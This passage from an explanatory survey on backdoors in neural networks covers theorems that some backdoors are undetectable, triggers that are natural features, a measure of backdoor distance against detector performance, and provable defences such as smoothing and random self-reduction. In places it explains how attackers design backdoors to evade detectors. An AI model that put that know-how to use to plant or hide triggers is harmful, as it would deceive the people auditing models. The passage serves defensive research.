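The last row comes from *Injecting Undetectable Backdoors in Obfuscated Neural Networks and Language Models* (Kalavasis, Sotiraki and colleagues, 2024). Obfuscation rewrites a program so that it behaves the same but its workings are unreadable, which a company might do to protect its intellectual property. The theorem compares backdoored networks with clean ones that have also been obfuscated, so it doesn't apply if the user insists on one that hasn't been obfuscated. Kalavasis and colleagues describe their constructions as purely theoretical. *Undetectable Backdoors in Model Parameters* (Choudhary, Patlan and colleagues, 2026) uses the hardness of sparse PCA to prove a white-box result for pretrained convolutional networks and vision transformers.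 This result compares backdoored models with clean ones that have random noise added to their weights.

These theorems don't describe models that an attacker has backdoored only by poisoning the training data. The attacker in the theorems controls the weights or the random numbers and designs the backdoor to be hidden, whereas ordinary training isn't designed to hide one. Goldwasser and colleagues don't expect backdoors made by data poisoning to meet their definition of undetectability, because methods such as spectral signatures have succeeded. The detection experiments are more direct evidence. HTell flagged 99% of its backdoored test models and 2% of the clean ones, which would be impossible if those backdoors were undetectable.

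### When the trigger is a natural feature

*Rethinking Backdoor Attacks* describes cases where there may be no difference between a backdoored model and a clean one, whereas cryptography hides a difference that exists. In one experiment, the researchers pasted hats onto some of the cat photographs in ImageNet and left the labels unchanged. The trained model then tended to label other images "cat" if they contained a hat. A photographer who liked cats in hats could produce the same dataset innocently. Training on either dataset would give the same model, so no detector could determine whether an attacker was involved.

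Natural backdoors in clean models are another example. Adding a tennis ball to a photograph can make an ordinary ImageNet classifier classify it as "tennis ball", and adding antlers makes CIFAR-10 models more likely to predict "deer".

Since every defence therefore has to assume something, *Rethinking Backdoor Attacks* proposes assuming that the trigger is the strongest feature in the training set. Let g(k) be a model's average margin on examples with a certain feature when k of its training examples have that feature. The feature's strength is

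s(k) = g(k + 1) − g(k)

If one more training example with a feature raises the average margin from 2.00 to 2.02, the feature's strength is 0.02. An algorithm can provably identify all the poisoned examples if the trigger is stronger than any other feature shared by the same number of examples, and if a linear formula accurately predicts how each training example affects the model's outputs.

The exact algorithm is too slow, so the researchers used an approximation, which still required 100,000 small networks for each of eight poisoned versions of CIFAR-10. Some versions had dirty-label poisoning and others had clean-label poisoning. Accuracy on triggered images was between 11% and 76% before filtering. After the researchers removed the most suspicious examples and retrained, it rose to between 83% and 85%, about the same as on clean images. Activation clustering and spectral signatures did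 much worse on most of the dirty-label versions.

The assumption failed at first on one version with 5% of the data poisoned. Each network had trained on a random half of the data, which contained so much poison that adding more made no difference, and the trigger's measured strength was close to zero. Training each network on only 30% of the data solved the problem.

Every dataset has a strongest feature, so this method, like spectral signatures, can clean a dataset but can't show whether anyone has tampered with it. According to the paper, any feature stronger than the trigger would make a better trigger, which is a good reason to remove both.

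### How far a backdoor moves the task

Most triggers are not perfectly natural, and the size of the difference may determine how easy they are to detect. Tang, Wang and colleagues (2022), in *Understanding Impacts of Task Similarity on Backdoor Attack and Detection*, define a "backdoor distance" between the task of a clean model and that of a backdoored one. They describe each task as a joint distribution of inputs and labels, D and D', and define

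d(D, D') = the largest possible value of [average of h under D − average of h under D']

where h can be any function of an input and its label with values between 0 and 1. This is the total variation distance again, now applied to whole tasks. It is 0 for identical tasks and 1 for tasks with nothing in common.

To compare attacks, Tang and colleagues divide the distance by the share of inputs on which the backdoor works and by a factor that reflects the amount of poison. This normalised distance is close to 1 if triggered inputs would almost never occur in clean data. It can be much lower only if triggered inputs look fairly ordinary and the backdoored model's class probabilities on them stay close to a clean model's. For example, suppose triggered inputs are as common in clean data as in the backdoored task. If a clean model gives them a probability of 0.6 for the true class and 0.4 for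 the target, and the backdoored model reverses these, the normalised distance is about 0.2. If the backdoored model instead gives the target a probability of 1, the normalised distance is about 0.6.

They tested six detectors on 800 clean and 4,800 backdoored models, covering six attacks and four datasets. "Detectability" is the accuracy of the best detector, rescaled so that guessing gives 0 and perfect accuracy gives 1. The table shows the results for CIFAR-10.

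| Attack | Normalised distance | Detectability |
|---|---|---|
| Patch (BadNets) | 0.98 | 1.00 |
| Wave pattern (SIG) | 0.99 | 1.00 |
| Mixture of two ordinary images | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Trigger that varies by image | 1.00 | 0.97 |
| Features made to resemble clean ones | 0.67 | 0.72 |
| Attack designed for a small distance | 0.37 | 0.27 |

Across the 24 combinations of attack and dataset, the correlation between distance and detectability was 0.978. This looks stronger than it is, because 16 of the 24 points lie near 1 on both scales and the other eight form two small groups. A second test, with nine settings of the last attack, gave a correlation of 0.980 but covered only CIFAR-10 and two detectors.

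Detectability also depends on which detectors are available. For the trigger that varies by image, the best result on CIFAR-10 came from MNTD, although MNTD did little better than guessing in the tests by Su and colleagues. Without MNTD, the attack's detectability would fall from 0.97 to about 0.6, but its distance would still be 1.00. The distance estimates are also uncertain. The last attack in the table has a listed distance of 0.37, but the paper's lower bound and its other estimates imply a distance of at least 0.52. The evidence supports a general link between distance and detectability, but not a precise formula.

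When a backdoor has a small distance, the model tends to predict the target class with low confidence, which a defender could exploit by rejecting uncertain predictions. On MNIST, however, rejecting every prediction with less than 80% confidence lowered a clean model's accuracy from 99.35% to 98.61%, and Tang and colleagues expect a larger loss on harder tasks.

### When a defender can provably succeed

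The undetectability theorems concern a defender who has to judge a model before seeing the trigger. A defender who screens inputs has an advantage, because the attacker must eventually reveal a triggered input. Christiano, Hilton and colleagues (2024), in *Backdoor defense, learnability and obfuscation*, study this situation as a game:

1. The attacker chooses a distribution of inputs and a clean function f from an agreed class of functions.
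2. A random draw from that distribution selects one input, x*, as the trigger.
3. The attacker chooses a backdoored function f* from the same class. It must give x* a different label from f, but can differ from f on at most a share ε of inputs.
4. The defender receives either f and a random input, or f* and x*, and has to say which.

The order of these steps is essential. If the attacker knew x* before choosing f, it could pick an f that outputs 1 only at x* and an f* that outputs 1 only at another random input. In both cases the defender would see a function that outputs 1 at a single random point and an unrelated input labelled 0, and could only guess whether the function was backdoored.

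With the steps in the right order and unlimited computing time, the defender's best chance of being right is

1 − Θ(VC · ε)

or 0.5 if that is larger. Θ hides a constant factor. VC is the class's VC dimension, the largest number of inputs that its functions can label in every possible way, and it measures how flexible the class is.

The defender predicts the label of the suspicious input from about m random examples labelled by the function under test, and rejects the input if the function's label differs from the prediction. The prediction can be wrong because the sample is too small, with probability at most VC/m, or because the sample includes an input that f* labels differently from f, with probability at most mε. If VC is 100, ε is one in a million and m is 10,000, each probability is at most 1%. Repeating the procedure with smaller samples and taking a majority vote reduces the failure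 rate to the order of VC · ε, or 0.01%.

In this game, a backdoor that affects fewer inputs is easier to detect, because it contaminates fewer of the defender's samples. But the VC dimension of a network with millions of weights can be in the millions, in which case the guarantee is useful only if ε is far below one in a million. The game also doesn't match a patch attack, because the attacker chooses the pattern and a patched photograph isn't a random draw from ordinary photographs.

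Limited computing time also constrains the defender here. Christiano and colleagues prove that if an efficient algorithm can learn a class of functions, the class also has an efficient defence. For small decision trees with uniformly random inputs, the defence takes no longer than classifying one input. But under cryptographic assumptions, they prove that no efficient defence exists for general polynomial-size circuits. A defender can therefore get a guarantee by accepting only models from an efficiently learnable class, but such models may be less accurate.

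### Removing a backdoor without detecting it

A user may not need to know whether a model has a backdoor if the backdoor can't affect the final answer. One option is for the company that trains the model to prove cryptographically that it followed the agreed procedure, but Goldwasser and colleagues warn that the proof must also cover the random numbers used in training. Such proofs currently take much more computation than the training itself. Fine-tuning the finished model is less reliable. Goldwasser and colleagues prove that an attacker can rewrite any neural network so that it computes the same function but gradient descent doesn't change it.

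They also analyse smoothing, which replaces the model's output at an input with its average output over random points nearby. Suppose a model with one input outputs −1 everywhere except in a pocket of width 0.01, where it outputs +1. Averaging over an interval of width 0.2 that contains the pocket gives −0.9, so the backdoor almost disappears. The method needs only a fixed number of queries and assumes nothing about the model, but it does assume that the correct answers change smoothly. It works only if the averaging distance is larger than the change the trigger makes, and a larger distance also blurs the model's correct answers. An attacker who knows the distance can use a bigger trigger, and a conspicuous patch may already be too big.

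Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues (2024), in *Oblivious Defense in ML Models*, remove some backdoors with techniques inspired by random self-reducibility, which means computing the answer for one input from the answers for random ones. If the correct function is linear, for example, then

f(x) = f(x + r) − f(r)

for any r. The defender picks r at random and never shows the model x itself, so a trigger in x has no special effect. In a finite number system where x + r is as random as r, a model that is wrong on 1% of inputs gives a wrong result at most 2% of the time, whatever x the attacker chooses. The defence needs only queries, so it works even on undetectable backdoors.

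The 2024 paper proves results of this kind for functions that are close to linear or polynomial. For functions whose Fourier representation is dominated by large terms, the defender can produce an entire clean model. These guarantees depend on the structure of the correct answers, which the attacker can't change. Photograph labels have no known structure like this, so defenders can't yet use the method to clean an image classifier.
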